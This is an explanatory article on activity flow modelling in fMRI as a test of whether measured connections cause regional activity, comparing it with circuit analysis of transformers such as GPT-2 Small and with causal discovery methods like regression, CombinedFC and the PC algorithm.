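# Activity flow simulation as a test of circuit explanations in brains and AI models

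## Explaining a network by its connections

Activity flow modelling is a neuroscience method for testing whether the connections between brain regions can account for the activity in those regions. A researcher measures the connections and feeds recorded activity from some regions into a simulation, which computes another region's activity as a weighted sum of what reaches it. The researcher then compares the result with a recording from that region that the simulation never received. Michael Cole, a neuroscientist at Rutgers University, introduced the method with colleagues in 2016. Cole's 2024 review, *The explanatory power of activity flow models of brain function*, counts 17 studies that used it up to 2023.

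Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Its researchers make a similar kind of claim, that a small set of connected components produces a particular behaviour. They mostly test such claims by disabling or replacing parts of an AI model and observing how the output changes. In both fields, a model of a network can predict the network's activity well and still be wrong about what causes it.

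### Nodes, activations and weights

A network consists of nodes and the connections between them. The researcher chooses what counts as a node. Each node has an activation, which is a number or a list of numbers that changes over time. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly activity at one end affects the other.

In human functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a node is usually a brain region containing a great many neurons. The scanner detects the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, not the firing of neurons. *Connectivity of the Brain in the Light of Chemogenetic Modulation* explains that this signal follows the oxygen in local blood and that researchers take it to reflect the general level of neuronal activity nearby. The BOLD signal is also slow. Forward and returning signals in the brain probably follow each other within 100 to 200 milliseconds, and Cole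 points out that fMRI blends them into one estimate.

Researchers make two kinds of fMRI recording. In the first, a person performs a task, such as looking at faces, and the researcher estimates each region's task-evoked activation, which is how much its signal changes with the task, usually averaged over many trials. In the second, a resting-state recording, the person lies in the scanner with nothing to do, and the activity is spontaneous and irregular. *Task vs. rest* (Di, Gohel and colleagues, 2013) found that the more strongly two regions' signals correlate at rest, the more often published task studies report the two regions active together. The match is not perfect, and the paper also found that the network of regions active together in tasks divides less sharply into separate modules than the resting network does.

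The transformer is the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token's position the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test model. Every layer contains two kinds of component, and both take input from the residual stream and add their output back to it.

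Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores each position it can draw on, then adds a mix of the information at those positions, weighted by the scores, to the current position. The second kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, passes each result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

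Since every component adds to the stream, its contents at any depth are a plain sum:

stream after layer L = token embeddings + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this sum as central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split the model's state into contributions from individual components. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as fixed for a given input. A transformer is still not a linear system, because each term in the sum depends nonlinearly on the terms before it.

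Heads and MLP neurons are the obvious nodes, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they each respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is typically a direction in activation space, or a pattern across many neurons, that corresponds to one concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the concept and that changing the activation also changes behaviour that involves the concept. Neuroscientists face the same problem with biological neurons. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out.

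### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

"Connection" can mean the wiring, a statistical relationship or a causal influence, and neuroscientists have a separate term for each.

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, send fibres directly to the prefrontal cortex, which is the example that *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers in Tinnitus* gives. In a transformer the learned weights play this part. No private cable runs between two heads, since everything passes through the residual stream, so a connection is strong when the directions in which an earlier head adds its output line up with the directions to which a later head is sensitive. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, turn this into a number:

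strength(A → B) = ‖OV(A) × QK(B)‖

OV(A) is the matrix that converts head A's input into its output, QK(B) is the matrix that determines where head B attends, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the product. Li and colleagues calculate the same kind of strength for the two other routes by which A's output can enter B, then add all three. The calculation uses only the weights and requires no text.

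Functional connectivity is a statistical association between the activity of two nodes. When people recall something, for example, the signals of the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus become more strongly associated. Li and colleagues ran 100,000 tokens of varied text through GPT-2 Small, recorded the size of each head's output at every token, and correlated these records for every pair of heads. Heads in the same layer receive the same stream, which inflates the correlations between them. The preferred version of the measure therefore first removes the part of each head's record that tracks the overall size of the stream.

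*Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines effective connectivity as the influence that one neural system exerts over another. Suppose an experimenter modifies neurons in an animal's hippocampus so that a drug will silence them, gives the drug, and sees activity in the prefrontal cortex fall. That fall is evidence of effective connectivity from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex. The equivalent in a transformer is to replace attention head A's output with its average value, run the model again on the same sentence, and measure how much head B's activity changes.

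These quantities do not always match. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* states that anatomical wiring "constrains but does not determine" effective connectivity. Li and colleagues found that wiring and correlation were only loosely related in transformers too. Across all the forward connections of GPT-2 Small, the correlation between structural and functional connectivity was −0.03, although it reached 0.20 within the middle and the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, it fell from 0.17 in the early layers to 0.01 in the late ones. Part of the reason may be that the measures reduce the whole relationship between two heads to a single number. But weights also describe only what one head could pass to another, and it may pass very little of that on a given sentence.

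Brain researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Cole treats "functional/effective connectivity" as one family of methods, reasoning that researchers who compute a statistical association usually want to find the causal influence behind it. He adds that no current method is thought to recover that influence perfectly.

### What a circuit claim asserts

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, made up of some of its components or features and the connections that carry information between them. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small correctly continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven roles. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others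 use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Besides identifying the important heads, this explanation describes what each one does and which feeds which, and it includes the claim that together they produce the behaviour. A researcher could be right about one part of this and wrong about another. For instance, the 26 heads might be the right ones but have different roles from those described, or the account might be accurate but omit a route outside the circuit that contributes much of the behaviour. Researchers often check whether the circuit by itself recovers the model's performance on a set of such sentences (its faithfulness). This more directly tests whether the heads together produce the behaviour than what each head does.

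Philosophers of science would call this a mechanistic explanation. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Lauren Ross and James Woodward, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes a mechanism as a causal system whose organised parts work together to produce an effect. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing anything about how.

Li and colleagues grouped GPT-2 Small's heads by functional connectivity, the correlations between heads, using ordinary text and no information about the task. They then compared the groups with the seven published roles. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the agreement was 0.41 with the simpler correlation measure and 0.37 with the preferred one. Shuffling the role labels gave about 0.17, and an otherwise identical network with random weights gave 0.05. The correlations therefore reflect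 the circuit weakly, but enough to suggest where to look. They could not replace the original experiments, since a correlation between two heads has no direction and may exist only because a third component drives them both.

### Predicting and explaining

Cole illustrates the problem of the third component with painkillers. People who take painkillers are more likely to die than people who do not, because diseases such as cancer cause both death and the pain that leads people to take them. An insurer could therefore predict deaths better than chance from painkiller purchases alone, even though the painkillers do not cause the deaths. The prediction would also work for new customers whose records were not used to build it. Testing a model on data kept out of it guards against mere memorisation of examples, but not against a hidden common cause, because that cause also affects the new data.

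Cole holds that good prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be the true causal one. Most possible models, such as random ones, predict badly, so requiring good prediction rules out a great many of them, though several may remain.

A change made from outside would settle the matter. On the interventionist account that Ross and Woodward set out, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the standard example of a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts storms well, but moving it by hand, at random, doesn't change the weather. The same entry describes a misleading manipulation, in which giving patients a pill helps them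 recover by raising their hopes rather than through the drug. Silencing a brain region or overwriting an attention head could likewise change the outcome by a route other than the one being tested.

A causal explanation, then, must answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It must correctly predict what would happen to the outcome if a part were changed, whether or not anyone ever makes the change. A generalisation can be causal even if it holds only within a limited range. Hooke's law, for example, correctly gives the force of a spring under moderate stretching but fails once the spring breaks. For the circuit in GPT-2 Small, the questions are what the model would output if a given head were disabled, or if the signal about the repeated name pointed to "Mary".

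The difference matters to neurosurgeons. Before an operation, they can use resting-state scans to map regions whose loss would seriously harm the patient. But functional connectivity does not by itself identify which regions are critical, and the maps can be too large or too small. *Resting-State vs. Task-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Neurosurgical Planning* therefore calls for checking the maps against direct electrical stimulation of the brain.

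Prediction and causal explanation are related, however. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* reports a view now current in statistics and machine learning, that causal relationships are the predictive ones that remain when spurious correlations are removed. On that view, the difficulty of a predictive test depends heavily on how the new data differ from the old. A model that still predicts correctly after someone has altered the system has passed a much harder test than one that predicts more data from the unaltered system.

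### Wiring that must be estimated and weights that can be read

Activity flow modelling raises this problem clearly when a simulation built on measured connections generates activity that it was not given. The researcher may have found what causes that activity, or only a good way of predicting it. Which of these is true depends largely on the connections, and neuroscience and AI research are in very different positions with regard to these.

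No one can accurately map the wiring of a living human brain. Diffusion imaging follows the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres. Its standard form cannot separate fibres that cross within one small volume of tissue, and the reconstructed long-range pathways include some that do not exist and omit some that do, according to *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness*. Electron microscopy, described in *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), can follow individual neural wires, but only through prepared tissue. Even a complete wiring diagram would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Most activity flow models of the human brain therefore take their weights from statistical associations between recordings, which can mislead, as the painkiller example shows.

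The interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the contrasts between studying artificial networks and studying brains in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can see every weight in an artificial network and record all its neurons, without noise, on as many inputs as they like. They can silence any neuron, set it to a chosen value or edit a single connection. Other laboratories can repeat the work on exactly the same network.

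Such access does not make the explanation easy to find. The Transmitter's essay cites results showing that a complete account of a network's circuits may, in the worst case, require a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small alone can be silenced in about 2 × 10⁴³ different combinations. But the access does allow a check that human neuroscience lacks. A researcher can estimate a transformer's connections from its activity alone, as if it were a brain in a scanner, and use them to predict held-out activations. The researcher can then look at the real weights and intervene on the real parts to find out whether a successful prediction came from the right causes.

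## How an activity flow model generates a held-out activation

An activity flow model normally needs a resting-state scan for the connections and a task scan for the activations, both from the same person. Cole divides the work into six steps: estimating connectivity, estimating activity, choosing sources and targets, running the model, comparing its output with the recording, and interpreting the parts. *Protocol for activity flow mapping of neurocognitive computations* (Cocuzza, Sanchez-Romero and Cole, 2022) explains in detail how to do this with free software from Cole's laboratory.

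### From two scans to one generated number

The researcher first uses the resting-state scan to estimate a weight for every pair of regions. The simplest weight is the Pearson correlation between the two regions' signals, which runs from −1 to 1. Multiple regression is now more common. The researcher picks one region as the target, finds the weighted sum of all the other regions' resting signals that best matches the target's, and repeats this for every region. For a cortex divided into 360 regions, this takes 360 regressions with 359 weights each.

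A regression weight differs from a correlation in two ways. It reflects only what a source contributes beyond all the other sources, so a signal shared by ten regions is not counted in full for each one. It also converts the source's units into the target's. A weight of 0.6 means the target's signal rises by 0.6 when that source rises by 1 and the others stay the same.

The activations come from the task scan. Because the BOLD signal is slow, the researcher uses the times the task started and stopped to predict the signal that a typical blood response would produce. A region's activation is the multiple of this predicted signal that best fits the region's recording. It is negative if the region's signal fell during the task.

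In the standard version every region takes a turn as the target node, and all the others serve as source nodes. The model then computes the target's activation:

aⱼ = f( Σ aᵢ × wᵢⱼ ), summed over every source i

Here aᵢ is the measured activation of source i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from source i to target j, and f is a transfer function, which turns the total input into an output. Artificial neural networks use the same equation, and their f might set negative totals to zero or squeeze every total into a fixed range. The fMRI models described below leave the total unchanged.

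Suppose a target has three sources, with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The model generates

(2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2

If the scan shows an activation of 1.5, the generated value is 0.3 too low. The measured activation is used only for this comparison. The three products are the estimated activity flows, which researchers inspect afterwards to see where a generated activation came from. Here the second and third flows cancel out, so the generated activation equals the flow from the first source.

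A real calculation has many more flows, and each is much smaller. The 2016 study that introduced the method gives an example from a region at the front of the brain during a simple movement task. The region's measured activation was 4.7, and the model generated 3.6. The sources were voxels, the small cubes that a scanner divides the brain into, and no voxel contributed more than 0.015.

The researcher repeats the calculation for every region in every task condition. With 360 regions and 24 conditions, this produces 8,640 generated activations per person to compare with the measured ones.

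In this procedure, "held-out" means only that the target's task activation stays out of the model. The researcher still uses the target's resting signal to estimate the weights. The weights therefore reflect how the target followed other regions at rest, and the test is whether the same relationship holds during a task. The method does not adjust the weights to fit task activations, unlike statistical models that learn the link between connectivity and activation from a training set of other people.

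The model uses measured activations as inputs for every prediction. For example, it uses region B's measured activation to predict region A, and A's measured activation to predict B. Because each generated value is computed directly from measured data, an error in one region never spreads to the next. Generating the whole pattern from a few inputs would be a harder test.

The equation also assumes that activity travels along all direct connections at once. Brains might route signals differently, which researchers can test by changing the weights. *Exploring the transmission of cognitive task information through optimal brain pathways*, for instance, keeps the equation but replaces the direct connections with estimates of other routes, including the shortest path between two regions.

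### Scoring the match

Most activity flow studies report the Pearson correlation, r, between the generated and the measured activations. It shows whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together and ignores their size. The coefficient of determination, R², does take size into account:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances of the measured values from their mean)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always outputs the mean of the measured values scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

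A model might generate 1, 2 and 3 for three regions whose measured activations are 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is 1, but the errors are 9, 18 and 27, and their squares add up to 1,134. The measured values differ from their mean by 10, 0 and 10, and the squares of those differences add up to 200. R² is therefore 1 − 1,134/200, or about −4.7. Guessing 20 for every region would give a higher R² of 0, although it would not show which region was the most active.

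Gaps like this occur with real data. The Cole Neurocognition Lab's *The Brain Activity Flow ("Actflow") Toolbox* comes with scans of 30 people, which the lab used to generate activations for 24 task conditions with several kinds of weight. Correlation weights gave a respectable r of 0.58 but an R² of −747. In a reasoning task, the generated activations, averaged across people, reached 558, while the largest measured one was 33. This is probably because many regions share signals at rest, and a sum of 359 correlations counts the shared part repeatedly. In the lab's results, regression weights largely fix the problem.

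The table also includes graphical lasso, which estimates the association that remains between two regions after accounting for all the others. To keep the estimates from fitting noise, it adds a penalty that pushes uninformative weights to exactly zero (Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, 2025, *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*).

| Weights | r | R² | Mean absolute error |
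|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.58 | −747.11 | 313.77 |
| Multiple regression | 0.78 | 0.57 | 7.54 |
| Graphical lasso | 0.84 | 0.70 | 6.34 |

Regression weights give a moderately higher r than correlations, but R² shows that the correlation model was useless for predicting how much activity reaches each region. For a claim about which regions are more active than others, r is enough. A claim that activity flowing over these connections produces the activation also requires the predicted amounts to match the actual ones, at least roughly.

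### The 2016 study

There were good reasons to expect the method to fail on fMRI. A region's activation might depend mainly on processing inside the region, which flows from other regions would not capture. The brain might also reconfigure its connections for each task, which would make weights from a resting scan wrong for that task.

The researchers first tried the procedure on a simulated network, where they knew the answer. The network had 300 units, each standing for a brain region, with random connections that formed three communities. They strengthened some connections and weakened others so that one community split into two. Each unit's activity was a nonlinear function of its inputs. They ran the network on random noise to imitate rest, stimulated groups of five units to imitate six different tasks, and converted the activity into slow, blurred signals like those of a scanner. From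 these signals, activity flow modelling recovered the pattern of task activations with r = 0.56 when the weights were correlations and 0.71 when they were regression weights. So a weighted sum could work reasonably well even though the units were nonlinear and the signals slow.

They then ran 4,000 simulations while varying two settings. Global coupling scaled the strength of all the connections between units, and local processing scaled the strength of each unit's connection to itself. Prediction improved as global coupling rose and worsened as local processing rose. This makes sense because the activity of other units is less useful for predicting a unit that mostly drives itself.

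Cole infers from this that, because the method works well on real scans, task activations in the human brain must arise mostly from interactions between regions and not from processing within them. The simulations do support the part about local processing. However, the researchers recorded every unit in their simulated network, so it contained no hidden common cause like those that could make predictions succeed in a real brain.

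For the human test, the team used scans of 100 unrelated adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. Each person had rested in the scanner for 56 minutes over two days and had performed seven tasks: matching emotional faces, gambling for money, listening to stories and arithmetic problems, moving their hands, feet and tongue, comparing the features of shapes, judging whether moving shapes were interacting socially, and holding images in memory. The team divided the brain into 264 regions.

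Brain activity is somewhat similar across tasks, so a model could score well without capturing anything specific to one task. For each task, the researchers therefore estimated the pattern common to the other six and removed it from that task's activations before testing the model.

The correlation between generated and measured activations averaged 0.48 across people and tasks with correlation weights, and 0.69 with regression weights. With regression weights, individual tasks ranged from 0.61 for emotional faces to 0.75 for social judgement. When the researchers averaged the generated and measured patterns across all 100 people before comparing them, the correlations were 0.66 with correlation weights and 0.91 with regression weights. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scans, and the researchers considered these higher figures better estimates of the true strength of the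 effect. But the higher figures describe a group map, so 0.69 is a better guide to how well the model does for one person.

The team squared the correlation of 0.91 to report that the model explains 83% of the variance. This measure differs from the R² defined above, and the model generating 1, 2 and 3 would score 100% on it. The team had also rescaled each task's activations to a common mean and spread, because they were interested in the pattern and not the absolute level. The results are strong evidence that the model reproduces which regions are relatively active, but much weaker evidence that it reproduces how active they are.

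A model can also score well across the whole brain and still be wrong in one area. When the team repeated the analysis with voxels instead of regions, the averaged predicted and actual maps for the shape-comparison task correlated at 0.95 but still differed in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. The score was also lower for regions beneath the cortex (0.67) than for the cortical networks, perhaps because the scanner picks up a weaker signal there.

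### Predicting people whose task scans stayed out

In the main analysis, each person's model used that person's own task activations as sources. A stricter version made its predictions without any data from the held-out person's task scan. The team sent the average task activations of the other 99 people through the held-out person's resting-state connections and compared the result with that person's real activations. The correlation averaged 0.45, ranging from 0.23 for emotional faces to 0.58 for social judgement.

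Individual differences in resting connections evidently carry information about individual differences in task activity, so this result reflects more than the resemblance between one person's brain activity and another's. The measured patterns of different people correlated at 0.20 on average. In a separate analysis, the researchers removed the pattern people had in common from both the connections and the activations, which reduced the resemblance between people to about zero. The procedure still worked on what was left, with an average r of 0.59.

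The study suggests a medical use for this method. Patients who are unconscious or cannot perform a task can still have a resting scan, and a model could use it to estimate how their brains would respond. The method would also help researchers study people who perform a task badly, whose unusual brain activity could be either the cause of the poor performance or its result. Good prediction might be enough for these purposes if the relationship found in healthy people holds in patients, which the study did not test.

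### What scrambled connections rule out

A sum over hundreds of regions might match the brain's activity even if the connection weights were assigned to the wrong regions. To check, the researchers built a null model that kept the measured activations and the weights but shuffled which region had which weights. A region in the visual cortex might receive all the weights of a region in the motor cortex, for example. Across 10,000 shuffles, the best result was r = 0.024, against 0.69 for the real model. When they repeated the test with correlation weights, the best shuffled result was −0.009.

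So it matters which region has which connections, not just what mixture of strong and weak weights the wiring has. Two further checks tested simpler explanations. Regions with stronger connections overall might just be more active in every task, but total connection strength was almost unrelated to task activation (r = −0.01). Some regions might also give a stronger signal in any scan, for instance because of their blood vessels, but the size of a region's resting fluctuations did not predict its task activation either (r = −0.005).

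Scrambling cannot detect a false connection between regions whose activity is correlated. Two regions, A and B, might have no connection but both be driven by a third region, C, which the scanner does not record. A's signal always equals C's, and B's is always 0.8 times C's. At rest, A therefore predicts B perfectly, and regression assigns a weight of 0.8 to a connection that does not exist. When a task raises C to 2, A rises to 2 and B to 1.6, and the model correctly generates 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for B. If the researcher gives B the weights of some other region, the prediction fails, so the false connection passes both the held-out test and the scrambling test.

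An intervention would expose the problem. If someone silenced A, the model would generate an activation of 0 for B, while the real B would stay at 1.6 because C would still be driving it. More scrambles would not help, since they all destroy the correlation along with the connection. According to the 2016 study, its weights lack information about the direction of influence, and future experiments that manipulate connectivity and activity flow could support firmer causal conclusions. Better estimates of the weights may reduce the problem, but none can fully correct for a region that nobody recorded.

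### Convergent eye movements

In *Distributed cortical network dynamics of binocular convergent eye movements in humans*, Hajebrahimi, Gohel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a basic movement, the inward rotation of both eyes used to focus on something near. Earlier research had linked this movement to four areas in each hemisphere: the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and three areas involved in controlling the eyes. The new study tested whether activity flowing in from the rest of the cortex could generate the activation of these eight regions.

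The 48 participants were healthy adults with an average age of 22. Each had a five-minute resting scan and performed four tasks. In the main task, they made convergent eye movements. The other three were looking at the same kind of display without converging, moving the eyes from side to side, and tapping the fingers. Each task had two versions, such as fast and slow, making eight conditions. The researchers divided the cortex into 360 regions and estimated the weights with graphical lasso. When one of the eight eye-movement regions was the target, they also excluded the other seven from the sources.

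Across all regions and conditions, the generated activations correlated with the measured ones at r = 0.69, with an R² of 0.47. For the convergence task alone, r was 0.66 and R² was 0.44. In the eight regions of interest, r was 0.86 in the left hemisphere and 0.77 in the right, but R² was only 0.52 and 0.37. The model evidently captured how activity in these regions varied between conditions better than it captured the amount of activity.

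The match was fairly robust. Weights from a second resting scan of 27 participants, taken up to a month after the first, generated the original task activations about equally well (r = 0.70). The correlation fell to 0.54 when the team also excluded all regions within 10 mm of a target, whose signals can blur into the target's.

In the eight regions, both the measured and the generated activations were higher when participants converged their eyes than when they only looked at the display. To estimate how much of this selectivity comes from the wider network, the researchers first compute an index of selectivity, which is the activation during convergence divided by the activation during looking. They then divide the generated index by the measured one, which gives 78% for the left hemisphere and 71% for the right. Because both are significantly above 50%, the researchers conclude that activity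 from the rest of the cortex accounts for most of the selectivity.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. A region that responds equally to both tasks has an index of 1, not 0. If the measured index were 1.3, a model that generated no selectivity would still score 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%. The direct comparison of the two tasks is better evidence. It shows that the model generates a real difference between them, but it doesn't measure what share of that difference the network explains.

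The researchers also tested which sources the model needs by restricting them to a few of the brain's large-scale networks:

| Sources | R², left | R², right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Visual, dorsal attention and cingulo-opercular networks | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Visual and dorsal attention networks | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Visual networks only | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Dorsal attention network only | −0.22 | −0.26 |
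| Primary visual cortex only | −0.52 | −0.51 |

A model with more sources has more chances to match the data, so the decline alone does not prove that convergence depends on the whole cortex. Hajebrahimi and colleagues therefore compared each restricted model with 1,000 models built from the same number of randomly chosen regions outside the networks in question. The random models had negative R² values and did worse than the restricted models. This comparison is more informative than scrambling all the connections because it tests whether these particular sources matter while leaving their weights intact.

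Several of the restricted models still generated more activity for convergence than for looking. The model with only visual networks did so in both hemispheres, even though its R² was close to zero. A model can therefore reproduce the contrast of interest while getting the activations badly wrong, and reporting only the contrast would hide this error.

The study covers only the cortex, leaving out the cerebellum and the structures beneath the cortex, which the authors acknowledge help control eye movements. Any of these could act as the unrecorded region C. If the cerebellum, for example, influenced both the visual areas and the eye-control areas, part of the match would look like activity flowing from one to the other across the cortex.

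## Better prediction from a less causal map

A connectivity estimate can contain false connections even when the researcher has recorded every region that matters. The number and kind of false connections depend on the estimation method. The method that produces the fewest often does not give the most accurate activity flow model, because some information that plays no part in causing a region's activity is very useful for predicting it.

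### How correlation and regression create false connections

Two regions, A and B, that are not directly connected still correlate if a third region, C, drives both (a confounder) or if A drives C and C drives B (a causal chain). In either case, an activity flow model with correlation weights sends activity directly from A to B over a connection that does not exist.

A correlation therefore shows only that two regions either interact, directly or through others and in an unknown direction, or share interactions with other regions (Reid, Headley and colleagues, 2019, *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*). The paper still argues that functional connectivity research should aim to identify causes, and that even correlations make some causal arrangements more likely than others. For instance, if regions A and B both correlate with C but not with each other,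 the most likely arrangement is that A and B both drive C.

Multiple regression removes the false connections that confounders and chains create, provided that the data include C. Once the regression accounts for C, A no longer helps predict B, and A's weight falls to about zero. But regression goes wrong when two regions drive a third, a pattern that statisticians call a collider. Suppose that a lawn gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler, and that the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather. Knowing that the sprinkler was off doesn't help us work out whether it rained unless we also know that the lawn is wet, in which case it must have rained. In the same way, a regression that accounts for the third region finds a relationship between the two that drive it, even if they are unrelated.

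Sanchez-Romero, Ito and colleagues (2023), in *Causally informed activity flow models provide mechanistic insight into network-generated cognitive activations*, illustrate these errors with a network of five regions and five connections, in which Z drives X and Y, and X, Y and K drive D. Correlation finds all five connections but adds a false one between X and Y, because Z drives both, and another between Z and D, because Z acts on D through X and Y. Regression removes the false connection between Z and D, but it connects X, Y and K to one another because all three drive D.

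Cole considers confounders and chains a much bigger problem than colliders in fMRI data. The evidence is that replacing correlations with partial correlations, which are closely related to regression weights, removes a very large number of connections. This would be expected if most correlations were indirect, although noisy estimates would also miss some real connections.

### CombinedFC and the PC algorithm

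CombinedFC, which Sanchez-Romero and Cole introduced in 2021, uses correlation to check regression. Two independent causes of the same effect have zero correlation but a nonzero regression weight. The method therefore runs the regression first, then deletes every connection between regions that do not correlate. In the five-region network, it correctly deletes the connections from K to X and Y, but it keeps the false connection between X and Y because Z makes them correlate.

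The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, avoids that mistake by accounting for as few regions as possible. It starts with a connection between every pair of regions and tries to delete each one:

1. It deletes the connection between any two regions that do not correlate. K loses its connections to X, Y and Z.
2. It tests the remaining pairs again, accounting for one other region at a time. X and Y no longer correlate once the algorithm accounts for Z, so it deletes their connection.
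3. It repeats the test with two other regions, then three, and so on, until it can delete nothing more. Z loses its connection to D when the algorithm accounts for both X and Y.

Regression controls for every region at once, and controlling for D creates the false connection between X and Y. The PC algorithm deletes that connection without controlling for D.

These deletions also provide evidence about the direction of the remaining connections. X and K are each connected to D but not to each other, and the algorithm found them uncorrelated without accounting for D. If D drove them both, or passed activity from one to the other, they would have correlated, so X and K must both drive D. The algorithm leaves Z's connections with X and Y without a direction because three arrangements would produce the same pattern of correlations: Z drives both, activity runs from X through Z to Y, or activity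 runs from Y through Z to X.

Once researchers have the connections, they estimate the weights with a new regression for each target region. The directed version uses only the target's inferred causes as sources, while the undirected version uses every region connected to the target. In the directed version, each weight is a causal hypothesis about how much the target would change if someone changed only that source.

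The algorithm relies on assumptions that brain data may violate. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), it assumes that no common cause is missing from the data and that every statistical test is correct. Some of the rules it usually uses to infer direction also assume that the network has no loops, but the brain has many. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues left those rules out because they thought inferring a wrong direction was worse than inferring none.

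Noise in the recordings can also make unconnected regions look connected. Suppose that C drives A and B, and that the scanner records C with as much noise as signal. Controlling for the recording of C then removes only half of the covariance between A and B, and the other half looks like a direct connection. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) tests this in 50 simulated networks. When signal and noise were equally strong, only 73% of the connections that a standard PC algorithm found were real. A version that corrects for noise raised this to 98%, but it found only 79% of the real connections, compared with 92% for the standard version.

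### Why a region's effects help to predict it

The best predictors of a region's activity are the regions in its Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model includes all of these, no other region can improve the prediction. A model that used only the direct causes would not give the best predictions, even if its causal map were perfect.

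A chain from X to Y to Z shows why effects help:

Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

X and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of Y is therefore 2, half of which comes from X, so X alone explains 50% of the variance. The rest is Y's own noise. X carries no information about that noise, but Z does, because Y passes it on. The best prediction from both regions is

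predicted Y = ½X + ½Z

The error of this prediction is half of Y's noise minus half of Z's noise. Its variance is ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is a quarter of Y's variance, so X and Z together explain the other 75%.

Now suppose external stimulation raises Z by 1. Y stays the same because no activity flows from Z to Y, but the model with both regions predicts that Y will rise by one half. The model with X alone is worse at predicting held-out data, but it correctly predicts no change.

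Ordinary task data might not expose the error. If a task raises X by 2, then Y and Z also rise by 2 on average, and the model with both regions correctly predicts a rise in Y of (½ × 2) + (½ × 2) = 2. But a researcher who read the two products as activity flows would conclude that half of the activity reaching Y came from Z, when none of it did. The model with X alone has a weight of 1 and also predicts 2, so this task cannot distinguish the two models.

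A task that acts on Y directly would favour the wrong model. If it raises Y by 2 without affecting X, then Z also rises by 2. The causal model predicts 0 for Y, while the model with both X and Z predicts 1. The second prediction is closer only because that model uses Z, which Y drives, to predict Y.

The other causes of an effect help for a similar reason. Suppose that a region W also drives Z, with the same strength as Y and a variance of 1. Z is now a poorer guide to Y, because part of its activity comes from W, and X and Z together explain only 67% of Y's variance. Subtracting the part due to W restores the figure to 75%:

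predicted Y = ½X + ½Z − ½W

Because of the collider error, W has a weight of −½ although it has no connection to Y and does not correlate with it. The weight is false as a claim about wiring, but it improves the prediction. With enough data from a simple linear network like this one, full regression gives weight to exactly the regions in the Markov blanket.

### Two hundred simulated networks

To find out how much this matters in practice, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues simulated 200 networks of 200 nodes each. The networks contained loops and had fewer colliders than common causes and chains. The researchers generated 1,000 time points of resting activity from each network and used them to estimate its connections. They then made small random changes to each network's weights, to imitate the difference between rest and a task, and fed a task signal into 10% of the nodes. They tested how well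 activity flow models with the weights estimated from rest generated the resulting task activations.

Because the researchers knew the true networks, they could also score the maps. Precision is the share of the connections found that are real, and recall is the share of the real connections that the method found. Neither score takes direction into account. The figures are medians:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Sources per target | Prediction (r) |
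|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.89 | 125 | 0.66 |
| Multiple regression | 0.56 | 0.85 | 16 | 0.87 |
| CombinedFC | 0.64 | 0.77 | 13 | 0.90 |
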